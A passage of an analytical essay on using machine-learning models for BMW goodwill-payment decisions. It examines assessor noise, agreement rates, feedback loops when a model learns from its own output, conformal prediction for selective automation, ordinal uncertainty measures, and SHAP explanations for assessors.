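Level noise comes from assessors who are generous or strict across the board, and pattern noise from assessors who react differently to particular cases. If level noise were 10 percentage points and pattern noise 15, the total would be about 18. Eliminating the level noise, perhaps by telling each assessor how her average compares with her colleagues', would reduce the total only to 15. Some pattern noise varies from day to day, since an assessor may judge the same case differently when she is tired.

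Noise within one market can be an error even if no amount is right. Two assessors who pay 40% and 60% might both be reasonable, but the company wants them to apply the same policy, and the customer who gets 40% has received less for a reason unrelated to her or her car. The differences also do not cancel out, because overpaying one customer will not bring back another who leaves because she received too little. Differences between markets need not be errors, because BMW allows each market to follow its own strategy.

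### What 85% agreement shows

Suppose BMW gave the same 100 files to two assessors who worked separately, and they agreed on 80. If a model agreed with the recorded decision on 85% of similar requests, that would not show that the model is better than the assessors.

The test covered only 100 files, so the true rate of agreement between the assessors could easily be anywhere from about 71% to 87%, and the model's lead may be due to chance.

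But let us assume that both figures are exact. A model can agree with assessors more often than they agree with each other simply by always choosing the most popular answer. Imagine that every file has one popular answer, which each assessor chooses with probability p, and one alternative. Two assessors agree if both choose the popular answer or both choose the alternative:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.80

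This gives p ≈ 0.89, so a model that always chose the popular answer would match the recorded decision about 89% of the time, and no model could do better on average. A model with 85% agreement would choose the popular answer on about 95 files out of 100. In about 11 of its 15 disagreements with the record, the model would have chosen the popular answer and the assessor would not.

Now suppose that assessors always agree on 60 of the files and are evenly split on the other 40. Two assessors will again agree on 80, the 60 easy files and half of the rest. On the split files, the model has an even chance of matching the recorded decision whatever it recommends, so its expected agreement overall is at most 80%. A result of 85% would be suspicious. The recorded requests might have been easier than the test files, or the model's inputs might have contained some trace of the assessor's decision.

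So the same 85% can be a good result or an implausible one, depending on how the disagreement is distributed. Either way, it does not show that the payments are right. If a mistaken guideline leads every assessor to refuse requests involving a certain defect, they will all agree, and the model will agree with them.

It is still useful to publish both how often a model agrees with experts and how often the experts agree with one another. *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026) reports both for an automated judge that grades financial models. Three experts labelled 460 cases. The judge matched their consensus in 86.7% of cases, while the experts agreed with one another in 89.4%. The judge's agreement with the experts fell from 91.2% on the most mechanical questions to 82.9% on valuation questions, which depend more on opinion. For goodwill, the BMW papers report only the model's figure. Without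 knowing how often two assessors would choose the same rank, we cannot tell whether 89% is close to the best possible result or well below it.

### When a copy outperforms the original

A model of a person's judgements can be more accurate than the person, an effect known as judgmental bootstrapping. This is a better argument for imitation than high agreement.

The psychologist Lewis Goldberg published the best-known demonstration in 1970. He used the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell from personality test scores whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a simple formula to each psychologist's judgements without using the patients' actual diagnoses. The psychologists' judgements had an average correlation of 0.28 with those diagnoses, compared with 0.31 for the formulas. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Robyn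 Dawes, 1979) reports this result with four others, and in all five the formulas did better than the judges they were fitted to.

The reason is that people apply their own policies inconsistently. We can think of each judgement as the sum of a policy and a lapse. The formula captures the policy and leaves out the lapse. If the lapses contain no information about the outcome, then

judge's correlation with the outcome = model's correlation with the outcome × judge's correlation with the model

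For example, if the model has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome and the judge has a correlation of 0.8 with the model, the judge can reach a correlation of only 0.4 with the outcome. An assessor who normally pays 70% for a certain fault but pays 40% when she is tired may therefore benefit from a model that always recommends 70% for that fault.

Dawes also found that, in Goldberg's data, a formula that gave every test score equal weight reached 0.34, better than the copies of the psychologists. Random weights reached 0.30 as long as they pointed in the right direction. Much of the benefit seems to come from combining sensible facts consistently, whoever chooses the weights. Kahneman and colleagues therefore recommend "reasoned rules", which give equal weight to about six to eight relevant facts and need no outcome data. A manufacturer could write such a rule for goodwill in an afternoon.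 It would be much easier to read than a model trained on hundreds of thousands of decisions, and it would make a good baseline. The manufacturer would first have to agree on whether each fact should count for or against a payment, which is easy for high mileage but harder for the price of the car.

These results do not carry over fully to goodwill. Goldberg could show that the copies were better because he had the diagnoses. At BMW, the correlations with the outcome are unknown, so we cannot use the equation to determine whether a model improves on the assessors. It is also doubtful that the equation's condition holds. When an assessor pays more than usual because a dealer's comment shows that the fault began under warranty, she has a good reason to depart from the policy, and a model that leaves out this departure loses relevant information. Kahneman and colleagues themselves expect algorithms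 to be less useful where decisions have several dimensions or depend on negotiation. Goodwill has both features, since the assessor weighs satisfaction against cost and the dealer argues for the customer.

A pricing experiment comes closer to a commercial decision of this kind. In *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions* (2024), Yael Karlinsky-Shichor and Oded Netzer worked with a company that sells aluminium to other businesses, where salespeople set the price of each order. The researchers built a model of each salesperson's past pricing. In a randomised experiment, salespeople saw their own model's price for some quotes and could then revise the price they had set. Profit on those quotes was roughly 10% higher than in the control group. Further analysis suggested that the models priced most orders better than the salespeople did, that the salespeople did better when the sale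 called for soft skills, and that a combination of the two did best.

This is evidence that a model of a person's decisions can improve the results of those decisions. But the company could see whether the buyer accepted each quote and how much profit it made, whereas a goodwill payment at first shows up only as a cost. By the same measure, the best goodwill policy would be to refuse everyone. Each salesperson also received advice from a model of his own decisions, which could correct his lapses but not move him towards his colleagues' prices. A goodwill model learns from all the assessors in a market, so it may also reduce the differences between them, but an assessor who was right to differ will receive advice to be more like the others.

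### Can consensus stand in for correctness?

Haas proposes the model's confidence as another substitute for outcomes. He argues that if the model is very confident about a request, experts have probably agreed about similar requests in the past, and since they know their job, the payment is likely to be fair and reasonable. Auditors and doctors often treat expert consensus as the best available standard when they cannot check a judgement directly. Haas adds the condition that the experts be independent and have diverse expertise, and warns that confidence is only a proxy.

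In an interview reproduced in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019), Kahneman says that averaging 12 underwriters' assessments of the same risk would eliminate the noise but leave the bias. If all 12 believe that old cars never deserve full payment, their average will reflect that belief just as strongly.

Even the noise disappears only if the judgements are independent. Suppose individual assessors' figures have a standard deviation of σ, and any two assessors' deviations have a correlation of ρ. The standard deviation of the average of n assessors is then

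σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If σ is 20 percentage points, the average of 12 independent assessments has a standard deviation of 5.8 points. If the assessments have a pairwise correlation of only 0.3, the standard deviation is 12 points, and adding more assessors can't bring it below about 11.

BMW's assessors are unlikely to be independent of one another, because those in the same market follow the same guidelines, answer to the same business specialists and often use the same decision matrix. Kahneman and colleagues note that most professionals learn to make judgements by listening to managers and colleagues rather than from their own mistakes. Agreement among assessors may therefore be useful evidence that they follow the guidelines, but it is weak evidence that the guidelines are good.

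The model's confidence also differs from consensus in the ordinary sense, which would require several experts to judge the same request. The model is trained on many similar requests, each decided once, and one person may have made most of those decisions. If one assessor in a small market handles all the requests about gearboxes and always refuses, the model will recommend paying nothing for gearboxes, with very high confidence.

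Having a panel discuss difficult requests might not solve this. In experiments Sunstein describes, about 3,000 people judged cases individually and then discussed them in groups of six. In 27% of cases, the group awarded at least as much as its most generous member had favoured beforehand. In one group, members started with figures from $200,000 to $10 million and settled on $15 million. These awards were meant to punish wrongdoers, and a discussion of gearboxes would probably provoke less outrage. But a company that wants independent opinions should still collect each assessor's figure before any discussion.

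### When the model learns from itself

The records in the 2022 paper are decisions that assessors made before they had the model. Once assessors see its recommendations, later records will partly reflect those recommendations. If the model suggests 70% and an assessor accepts without forming her own view, the record will still show 70% as an expert's choice. The next version of the model will then be trained on that record as an example of a correct decision.

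Suppose half of assessors refuse a certain kind of request and half pay it in full, and the model recommends full payment. Suppose also that assessors accept the recommendation without judging the case 80% of the time, and otherwise decide as before. The new records will contain 90% full payments and 10% refusals. A model retrained on them will appear to reflect a strong consensus on a question that still divides the assessors.

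The reported accuracy also rises, even though the model has not improved. If the model would match an assessor's independent judgement 80% of the time, and assessors accept 80% of recommendations without making their own judgement, it will agree with the recorded decisions 96% of the time (0.80 + 0.20 × 0.80).

The loop also delays the effect of policy changes. If a budget cut lowers what assessors would independently pay from 60% to 50% on average, but the model still recommends 60%, the new records will average 58% at the same rate of acceptance. If the company retrains the model on only the latest records, each round will close just a fifth of the remaining gap to 50%.

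A deliberate tilt can grow in the same way. Suppose each round of training makes the model two percentage points more generous than its records, as a cost matrix or smoothed labels might. The first model pays two points more than the assessors would. Its recommendations raise the next set of records, and the next round of training adds two points to those. If assessors accept a share a of recommendations without judging, and the tilt is s, the model eventually settles at

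assessors' independent average + s/(1 − a)

With a tilt of two points and a share of 80%, the model ends up ten points more generous than the assessors, although the company asked for only two. If the company also adds the model's automated decisions to the training data, a equals 1 for those cases, and the drift continues until it reaches the end of the scale.

Haas proposes retraining the model on new decisions by having it pass uncertain requests to an expert and learn from the expert's answers. He warns that this must not perpetuate existing biases, but he also suggests making the expert's work easier by showing a shortlist of likely answers from the model. The expert's answers would then no longer be independent of the model.

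A company can keep some decisions independent of the model by asking assessors to enter their own figure for a random sample of requests before they see the recommendation. It can then test the model on those requests alone and give them more weight in training. The company would lose some of the time the model was supposed to save, and it would have to label these decisions, because its records would not otherwise show whether an assessor chose 70% herself or accepted the model's recommendation of 70%.

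## Which cases can the model settle alone?

A model's rate of agreement with assessors is an average over easy and difficult requests. If a company could tell in advance which requests were easy, it could let the model settle those and leave the rest to its assessors. **Selective automation** does this by having the model settle only the cases in which its uncertainty is below a set limit. **Coverage** is the share of cases the model settles.

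The company therefore needs a measure of uncertainty for each recommendation. The model's own probabilities can be unreliable, since answers it gives a probability of 90% may be right only 75% of the time. Haas and Hüllermeier (2024) use conformal prediction, which checks the model's probabilities against cases outside its training data. According to Bellotti and Zhao's *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025), Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and their colleagues developed the method in the 1990s.

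### Conformal prediction step by step

A conformal predictor gives a set of plausible answers instead of a single one. For a goodwill request, the set might contain only full payment, or both partial and full payment. The inductive version, which Haas and Hüllermeier use, works as follows:

1. The developers set some past requests aside as calibration cases and train the model on others.
2. They choose a nonconformity score, a number that measures how badly an answer fits the model's prediction.
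3. They calculate this score for the assessor's actual decision in each calibration case.
4. They choose an error rate ε and sort the n calibration scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.
5. For a new request, they calculate the score of every possible answer. The set contains the answers that score no higher than the threshold.

For the ranking layer, Haas and Hüllermeier build the score from the layer's two probabilities:

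soft rank = 1 + P(some payment) + P(full payment)

The soft rank runs from 1 (no payment) to 3 (full payment), and the score of each rank is its distance from the soft rank.

Suppose there are only nine calibration cases, with scores of 0.02, 0.04, 0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.15, 0.21, 0.30 and 0.70. With an error rate of 10%, the threshold is the ninth score, 0.70, because 10 × 0.9 = 9. In each of two new requests, the dealer asks BMW to pay the full €903.30 for parts. For the first, the model gives a probability of 97% that an assessor would pay something and 92% that she would pay everything. For the second, the probabilities are 90% and 45%.

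| Request | Soft rank | Score of none | Score of partial | Score of full | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.89 | 1.89 | 0.89 | 0.11 | Full |
| Second | 2.35 | 1.35 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Partial, full |

If BMW automates only requests whose set contains a single answer, it pays €903.30 on the first request without an assessor opening the file and sends the second request to an assessor.

If the new request and the nine calibration cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the score of the new request's true answer is equally likely to take any of the ten positions when we sort all ten scores. There is a 90% chance that it is not the highest, and in that case the set contains the true answer. Exchangeability is the only condition, so this holds even for a poor model. However, a poor model will have high calibration scores and a high threshold, so most of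 its sets will be too large for automation.

A set can also be empty. In the example, an error rate of 20% lowers the threshold to 0.30. The first request's set still contains full payment, but the second request's set is empty because no rank is within 0.30 of 2.35. Haas and Hüllermeier treat an empty set as a sign of uncertainty and send the request to a person.

Accepting a higher error rate therefore does not always lead to more automation. With this score, a threshold below 0.5 never puts two ranks in a set, but it leaves unclear requests with none. A threshold of 1 or more puts at least two ranks in every set, so coverage is highest somewhere in between. When Haas and Hüllermeier automated only clear answers, coverage fell to zero at error rates of 3% and below. The setting that gave them about 70% coverage for labour had an error rate of 37%, though this counts empty sets as errors.

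Partial payments need a second check because the percentage is still undecided. Additional models predict a lower and an upper limit for it, and calibration moves both limits outwards or inwards by a fixed amount. If the limits for a request are 47% and 53% and calibration adds two points on each side, the interval runs from 45% to 55%. A company that allows intervals of up to ten points, an example limit Haas and Hüllermeier use, can then pay the model's figure of 50% automatically. It would send a request with an interval from 33% to 67% to an assessor.

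### The test at BMW

Haas and Hüllermeier evaluated the method on 15,397 requests that assessors had judged for one of BMW's national sales companies, using 13,164 to train the models, 693 to calibrate them and 1,540 to test them. (The paper's counts of refusals, partial payments and full payments add up to 15,675, so at least one of its figures must be wrong.) This time, the cost matrix favoured neither customers nor the manufacturer.

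The error rates and uncertainty limits for the two layers give four settings to choose. Haas and Hüllermeier tried 1,000 random combinations and kept the Pareto-optimal ones, those that no other combination could beat on one aim without doing worse on another. A manager could then choose from these. The paper lists some of the options:

| Coverage, labour | Agreement, labour | Coverage, parts | Agreement, parts |
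|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 91.9% | 100% | 90.2% |
| 80.2% | 96.4% | 80.6% | 95.8% |
| 69.0% | 97.8% | 70.7% | 98.1% |
| 51.6% | 99.4% | 49.2% | 99.1% |
| 19.8% | 100% | 24.1% | 100% |

When the model decides only about 70% of cases, its agreement with the assessors rises from 92% to 98% for labour and from 90% to 98% for parts. The paper does not specify how close a partial percentage had to be to count as agreement.

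Letting the model settle only the clearest requests lowers its disagreement rate without improving the model itself. If it settled all of 10,000 labour requests, it would disagree with the assessors on 8%, or 800. If it settled only the 7,000 clearest, it would disagree on 2% of those, or 140. The other 660 disagreements would be among the 3,000 requests left to people, where the model would have disagreed with the assessor 22% of the time. Selective automation sorts the requests well, but it leaves assessors with a harder caseload, and any recommendation they see for these requests is much less reliable than the headline figure suggests.

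The averages in the table also don't show how often the model disagrees with the assessor on the requests that higher coverage adds. In the test, the 69% option settled 1,063 labour requests with 23 disagreements, and the 80% option settled 1,235 with 45. If the larger group includes all of the smaller one, the model disagreed with the assessor on 22 of the 172 added requests, or about one in eight. Going from 80% to full coverage adds 305 requests and 79 disagreements, about one in four. When choosing between the 69% and 80% options, it is more useful to ask whether BMW would accept a disagreement rate of one in eight on the added requests than to compare the overall agreement rates of 97.8% and 96.4%, which can make the difference look negligible.

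Results in practice are likely to be somewhat worse. Haas and Hüllermeier chose the best options using the same 1,540 requests on which they report results, so some options may have looked best by chance. They did find the same general trade-off in a ten-fold cross-validation with fixed limits. The samples are also small. With 23 disagreements in 1,063 requests, the true rate of agreement could easily be from about 96.8% to 98.6%. The 100% agreement for labour is based on 305 requests, so the true disagreement rate could still be about 1%.

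The saving in work may also be smaller than 70%. Haas and Hüllermeier built separate models for labour and parts, and an assessor has to open the file if either prediction is uncertain. The company can settle 69% of requests without an assessor if the uncertain labour and parts predictions fall on the same requests, about 49% if the two kinds of uncertainty are unrelated, and could settle as few as 40% if they fall on different requests.

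The model also settles refusals more readily than payments. Haas and Hüllermeier suggest that this could be an advantage, since refusals carry the least financial risk. That is true for BMW, but a customer wrongly refused by the model has to pay the whole bill. In BMW's existing process, only an assessor can finally refuse a request, and selective automation would remove this protection. BMW could keep it by automating only payments, but coverage for labour could then not go much above half, because assessors refused almost half of the labour requests in this data.

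### A guarantee on average

With an error rate of 10%, conformal prediction guarantees that at least 90% of all sets will contain the assessor's decision on average. This guarantee covers all requests together, so the agreement rate for automated payments can be lower. Suppose that 70 out of 100 requests have a single answer in the set and are automated, while the other 30 have two or three answers. Larger sets are more likely to contain the assessor's decision. If all 30 of them do and ten of the automated requests are wrong, the 90% guarantee is still met, but only 60 of the 70 automated payments, or 86%, match the assessor's decision. Haas and Hüllermeier therefore offer no guarantee for automated payments and rely on the measured trade-off instead.

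The guarantee does not hold for each group of customers either. Bellotti and Zhao give the example of a medical system with a target of 90%. Its sets contain the right diagnosis for 89.5% of patients overall, but for 94% of men and 85% of women. With goodwill payments, the sets might contain the right answer more often than the target for a common car and less often for a rare one, and the average would not show the difference.

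One remedy is Mondrian conformal prediction, which calculates a separate threshold for each group from that group's own calibration cases. Bellotti and Zhao tested it on income data and on images of skin lesions. The ordinary method fell well short of its target for two minority groups in each data set. Separate thresholds came close to the target for all groups by making the sets larger. For a car maker, larger sets would mean settling fewer requests from owners of rare cars automatically. Those owners might wait longer for an answer, but a person would read their request.

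Each separate threshold also needs enough calibration cases. If BMW divided its 693 cases evenly among 20 vehicle series, each series would have about 35. With a target of 90%, the share of sets that contain the right answer would typically vary by around five percentage points between samples of 35, compared with about one point for samples of 693. The company also has to choose the groups in advance, and separate thresholds for vehicle series would not help customers of a particular dealer.

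Concept drift is a more serious problem because it breaks the condition the guarantee depends on. Suppose the model settles certain requests with full payment and agrees with assessors on 98% of them. BMW then cuts the goodwill budget, and assessors start to pay only part of the cost in a fifth of these cases. The model now matches what assessors would decide in about 78% of cases. Its measured uncertainty stays the same, because the mileage, defects and other inputs have not changed and so produce the same probabilities and sets as before.

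Bellotti and Zhao describe a warning system called conformal testing. The company calculates how unusual each new decision is compared with the calibration cases. If nothing has changed, unusual decisions should appear at a predictable rate, and a surplus suggests that the calibration is out of date. But the test requires new decisions by assessors, who do not see the automated requests, so the company needs people to judge a random sample of those as well. It would also need this sample to recalibrate the model, because the requests that normally reach assessors are the difficult ones.

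Drift can also come from the cars. Haas mentions the move from combustion engines to electric motors, which changes the facts that matter for a goodwill decision. An unfamiliar car may not produce an empty set, because the BMW score depends only on the soft rank. If the model happens to give a new electric car a soft rank of 2.95, the request looks clear even though the car is unfamiliar. A nonconformity score can also measure how closely the inputs resemble past cases, and a car maker that often launches new models would benefit from adding such a check.

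### Why ordered ratings need their own measures

The soft rank also works poorly for the most controversial requests. Suppose assessors would refuse a request 48% of the time, pay part of it 1% of the time and pay it in full 51% of the time. The probability of some payment is then 52%, and the soft rank is 1 + 0.52 + 0.51 = 2.03. A request that every assessor would pay in part has almost the same soft rank, 2. With the threshold of 0.70 from the earlier example, the set contains only partial payment, so the request looks clear.

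The ranking layer, however, recommends full payment, because both of its probabilities are above 50%. The published rule checks how many ranks are in the set but not whether the recommended rank is one of them. A system that followed the rule literally would automatically pay in full on a request that assessors refuse almost half the time. Agreement was high in the test, so such requests were probably rare among the ones the model settled, but Haas found some goodwill requests with peaks at opposite ends of the scale. Requiring the set to contain the recommended rank would catch this mistake.

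The most common measures of uncertainty have similar trouble with ordered ratings. Entropy, the standard choice for unordered categories, is

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the probability of rating k. It depends only on the sizes of the probabilities, so moving them around the scale makes no difference. This is reasonable if the categories are cats, dogs and horses, but not if they are payments. In his thesis, Haas illustrates the problem with four distributions over five ratings:

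| Ratings 1 to 5 | Entropy | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 40%, 30%, 10%, 15%, 5% | 1.39 | 1.53 |
| 40%, 10%, 30%, 15%, 5% | 1.39 | 1.63 |
| 40%, 10%, 15%, 30%, 5% | 1.39 | 1.95 |
| 40%, 10%, 15%, 5%, 30% | 1.39 | 2.89 |

(The variances follow from the probabilities in the table. Haas prints slightly different values in the same order.)

All four distributions have the same entropy, the same highest probability and the same gap between the two highest probabilities, so these three common measures cannot distinguish them. Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, nearly doubles from the first row to the last. If the model always chose a rating of 1, it would be wrong 60% of the time in all four cases. But the average error would be 1.15 steps in the first case and 1.75 in the last, where there is a 30% chance that the assessor would choose the opposite end of the scale.

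Variance assumes that neighbouring ratings are equally far apart. This is doubtful for ratings like "poor", "fair" and "good", but BMW's contributions rise in equal steps of ten percentage points, so the assumption is sound at least in financial terms. To a customer, though, the step from nothing to 10% may feel larger than the step from 40% to 50%.

Haas and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty quantification in ordinal classification*, also propose a method that does not need equal distances. It cuts the scale between each pair of neighbouring ratings, asks how uncertain the model is about which side of the cut the answer lies on, and adds up the results. For the three goodwill ranks, with variance as the measure at each cut, this gives

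U = P(some)(1 − P(some)) + P(full)(1 − P(full))

U is 0 when the model predicts a partial payment with certainty. For the controversial request above, U is about 0.50, practically the maximum. BMW could calculate U from the two probabilities its ranking layer already produces, without training another model.

The measures that take distance into account performed better than the conventional ones on seven sets of goodwill data in that paper. Haas and Hüllermeier also compared such measures on 23 public data sets in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025; published in *Machine Learning*, 2026). They rejected the cases each measure rated most uncertain first and calculated how quickly the errors fell. Across all the types of uncertainty tested, the distance-aware measures were significantly better at reducing the average size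 of errors, but there was no significant difference in the number of errors. For a car maker, the advantage would therefore be fewer large mistakes, such as refusing a customer whom an assessor would have paid in full, rather than more exact matches.

The second paper also separates two sources of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variation in the decisions themselves, and epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge. To estimate them, Haas and Hüllermeier train ten models on different random parts of the data. With just two models, for example, if both assign equal probability to 30% and 70%, they both predict that assessors are divided, and the uncertainty is aleatoric. If one assigns all its probability to 30% and the other to 70%, the uncertainty is epistemic. The variance is the same in both cases, but more records could resolve the disagreement between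 the models, while a division among assessors requires the company to decide its policy. In the experiments, the two kinds of uncertainty tended to flag the same cases, so the distinction may be less useful in practice than in theory.

When Haas and Hüllermeier gave the models data from an entirely different source, measures based on entropy were better than variance at detecting that it was unfamiliar. A company may therefore need one measure to find controversial requests and another to find unfamiliar cars.

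*Reliable Conformal Prediction for Ordinal Classification Using the Ranked Probability Score* (Haas, Killmaier and colleagues, 2026) changes the score itself. The new score adds up squared errors in the cumulative probabilities, the probabilities that the rating is at or below each level. When the model is certain that a payment should be partial, the score is 0 for partial and 1 for each of the other ranks. For the controversial request, it is roughly 0.5 for all three ranks, so the request no longer looks clear. On several image and tabular datasets, the method balanced small prediction sets and small misses well compared with existing methods.

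The training method also affects how well the model's probabilities reflect uncertainty. If three neighbouring ratings are equally likely and the training penalises the expected distance from the right answer, the model does best by giving the middle one a probability of 100%. The middle rating may be a sensible recommendation, but the 100% makes a three-way disagreement look like certainty. Haas and Hüllermeier found that ordinary cross-entropy training, which rewards probabilities that match the true likelihoods, gave better measures of uncertainty.

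### From shadow mode to automation

Haas proposes introducing a goodwill model in stages. After development, the model runs in shadow mode, where it produces a recommendation for each request but assessors decide as before, without seeing it. The next stage is decision support, and the last is automated decisions within the limits set by selective automation. At every stage, experts monitor the decisions, and the company can return to an earlier stage if circumstances change.

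Shadow mode is particularly valuable because the assessors still decide independently of the model. A company could use it to test the BMW result on new requests that the model would have settled, and 1,000 of them would be enough to measure an agreement rate of about 98% to within roughly one percentage point. The requests would also be newer than the training data, so the test would reflect drift. Decision support ends the assessors' independence, so a company should set the limits for the last stage before it leaves shadow mode, or keep some decisions independent.

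In describing the rollout, Haas does not specify how much agreement a company should require before moving to the next stage, or how large a drop should send it back. It would be wise to decide both in advance, because a manager who has already reported the savings will be reluctant to give them up. Going back also requires enough assessors. If the model settles 7,000 of 10,000 requests and the company then switches it to decision support, assessors must judge all 10,000 instead of 3,000. A company that has reduced its staff to match the smaller number cannot easily do this, and may keep an outdated model running instead.

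Haas's September 2025 thesis states that goodwill requests at BMW were "currently" assessed either by fixed rules or by people, and it presents the staged rollout as a proposal. The published 98% agreement rate comes from a test on past requests in one market, not from payments a model made to customers. BMW may have gone further since, but these publications do not show that a learned model has settled a real goodwill request on its own.

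## Do explanations let people check a recommendation?

Unless a model settles requests by itself, an assessor has to decide whether to accept its recommendation, and a figure of 70% alone gives her little basis for deciding. Haas and colleagues tried to solve this problem at BMW by adding explanations to the existing model's recommendations. A separate program runs after the model and identifies which facts in the request led to the figure.

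### How SHAP divides up a recommendation

The program uses SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017. The baseline is the model's average recommendation over a set of reference requests. SHAP divides the difference between this baseline and the actual recommendation among the facts of the request, using a formula that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing a joint gain among the players of a game.

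Suppose, for illustration, that a model uses only three facts. A car is four years old and has done 140,000 km, and its owner has had it serviced regularly. The model recommends 70%. To find out how much each fact contributed, SHAP withholds some of the facts, fills the gaps with values from the reference requests, and averages the resulting recommendations:

| Facts supplied | Average recommendation |
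|---|---|
| None (the baseline) | 50% |
| Age | 60% |
| Mileage | 30% |
| Service history | 60% |
| Age and mileage | 40% |
| Age and service history | 70% |
| Mileage and service history | 60% |
| All three | 70% |

Adding the service history raises the average by 10 points when the mileage is missing, but by 30 points when it is there. SHAP averages over every order in which the facts could arrive:

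contribution of a fact = average over all orders of (recommendation with the fact − recommendation just before adding it)

The service history arrives before the mileage in half of the orders and after it in the other half, so its contribution is 20 points. The same calculation gives +10 for age and −10 for mileage, and the contributions always add up to the recommendation:

50 + 10 − 10 + 20 = 70

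The table shows an average of 70% for a car of this age and service history, whether or not the mileage is included. The explanation "high mileage: −10 points" averages two situations. High mileage lowers the average by 20 points when the service history is missing and doesn't change it when the model has the service history. An assessor who reads the explanation might wrongly conclude that the customer would have received 80% if she had driven less.

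The contributions also depend on the reference requests. If BMW compared this car only with regularly serviced cars that were otherwise similar to the original reference group, the baseline would be 60%, age would still contribute 10 points, and mileage and service history would contribute nothing. The model and its recommendation would be the same. Both explanations are correct, but they compare the car with different groups, so an assessor needs to know which group was used.

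BMW's model had 26 inputs in this study, which gives about 67 million combinations of supplied and missing facts. Haas and colleagues therefore used Kernel SHAP, which estimates each input's contribution from a sample of these combinations, using 3,000 evaluations per explanation. Filling in the missing facts with random values can also produce cars that do not exist, such as a one-year-old car that has been driven 300,000 km. The model's outputs for such cars affect the explanation, even though no assessor has judged one.

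### Rules and counterfactuals

A rule gives conditions under which the model reaches the same answer. In the example, it might be: "If the car is under five years old and the owner had it serviced regularly, the model recommends 70%." This shows that mileage does not matter for such cars, which the SHAP figures do not show. However, a rule covers only some requests, and a model with 26 inputs may need so many rules that nobody can follow them all.

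A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the request, usually the smallest, that would have led to a different recommendation. If half of the reference cars had regular servicing, the 40% shown in the table for age and mileage alone is the average of 70% with regular servicing and 10% without it. Without regular servicing, this customer's car would therefore get 60 points less, although SHAP attributes only 20 points to servicing. The figures differ because SHAP compares her car with an average one and splits the joint effect of mileage and servicing between the two, while the counterfactual changes only the servicing.

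### The BMW study

Haas and colleagues propose a six-phase process. Developers identify the people who build, use and check the system, choose a type of explanation for them, design how to display it, build it, test it technically, and then ask the same people whether it meets their needs. If it does not, the developers revise it.

The second phase was a survey of 36 people who worked on goodwill in the market where BMW planned to introduce the system: 16 assessors, 12 IT specialists, and eight people in supervisory roles, such as business specialists, auditors and managers. Respondents read a plain-language description and an example of each type of explanation, and rated how useful it would be on a five-point scale.

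The answers were nearly the same for every type of explanation. The median answer was "agree" for rules, counterfactuals, similar past cases and feature importance (the family of methods that includes SHAP). The one exception was feature importance for individual requests, where the IT specialists and supervisors strongly agreed, while the assessors, who would have to use the explanations every day, agreed. Haas and colleagues concede that many participants may not have understood the differences between the types.

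The researchers had expected people to prefer rules, because BMW already used a rule system. They suspect that bad experiences with that system, which was about ten years old and had become very complex, put people off rules. They had also expected supervisors to want an overview of the whole model, but supervisors too preferred explanations of individual cases.

The researchers then designed four displays of the SHAP results, two charts and two texts. One text listed the most influential facts, and the other set the facts in favour of the dealer's claim against those that supported a lower payment. In a survey of 23 people (11 assessors, six IT specialists and six supervisors), roughly half of all respondents and nearly two thirds of the assessors chose the text with arguments for and against. With only 11 assessors, the true share among assessors could be anywhere from about 39% to 90%,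 but even 39% is above the 25% we would expect if they had no preference. The text with arguments for and against only ranks the facts, so an assessor cannot see whether the top one contributed 5 points or 50.

### Faithfulness and stability

An explanation is faithful if it describes what the model does. To test this, Haas and colleagues took 578 requests and replaced the facts in each with random values, starting with the one SHAP ranked most important and working down, and measured the model's error after each replacement. The error jumped after the first replacement and kept rising until it levelled off. Replacing facts in any order would eventually raise the error, so the early jump is the better evidence that SHAP had identified facts the model relied on.

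An explanation is stable if it barely changes when the request barely changes. The researchers altered 100 requests slightly, for example by moving the mileage by up to 100 km, the age by up to a month and the costs by up to 10 currency units. Haas reprints the results:

| What changed | Labour | Parts |
|---|---|---|
| The recommendation | 1% of requests | 0% |
| The two most important facts | 4% | 0% |
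| The three most important facts | 12% | 18% |
| The five most important facts | 47% | 53% |

Haas and colleagues consider the explanations stable enough because the recommendation and the top two facts rarely changed. But the texts list the top 15% of facts in each direction, about four each way when there are 26. A customer who drove another 100 km before visiting the dealer could get the same payment with noticeably different reasons. This may not bother an assessor who reads only the top of the list, but it would be awkward if the dealer passed the whole list on to customers.

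### What the surveys measured

Haas and colleagues report that the 23 people surveyed also responded to three statements, and the median answer to each was "agree". Two of the statements were that the explanation had increased their trust in the system and that it would help them finish faster. The other was "I would follow the contribution suggestion for the cases because of the explanation."

This is good news for a company that wants its staff to use the model, but an auditor can't tell from it whether an assessor might follow a suggestion after checking it or because the text sounded reasonable. The survey did not test whether people could spot wrong recommendations, and it had no comparison group without explanations. Haas and colleagues also interpret the lack of a significant difference between the groups as a sign that everyone agreed, but a test on groups of six could reliably detect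 only very large differences. BMW funded the study and employed two of its authors, including the lead author, though the paper states that the company as funder had no part in the design or analysis.

*Show me the evidence* (2026) warns that more trust may lead to over-reliance, which it defines as accepting a system's output when it is wrong or leaving decisions to the system when this is inappropriate. It suggests monitoring whether assessors start to agree or disagree with the model too uniformly. It also suggests that assessors form their own view first and consult the explanation when the model disagrees. This is a sensible precaution, but assessors would then have no reason to look at the explanation when they and the model make the same mistake.

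BMW could measure directly whether explanations help assessors reject bad recommendations. It could give assessors a mixture of sound recommendations and ones that clearly break a written guideline, show explanations for a random half, and compare how many of the bad ones they reject with and without explanations. Detecting an increase in the share rejected from 40% to 50% would require about 390 judgements of bad recommendations with explanations and 390 without. With 16 assessors, that is about 50 bad recommendations each, or somewhat more because judgements by the same person tend to be similar.

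### Experiments with wrong advice

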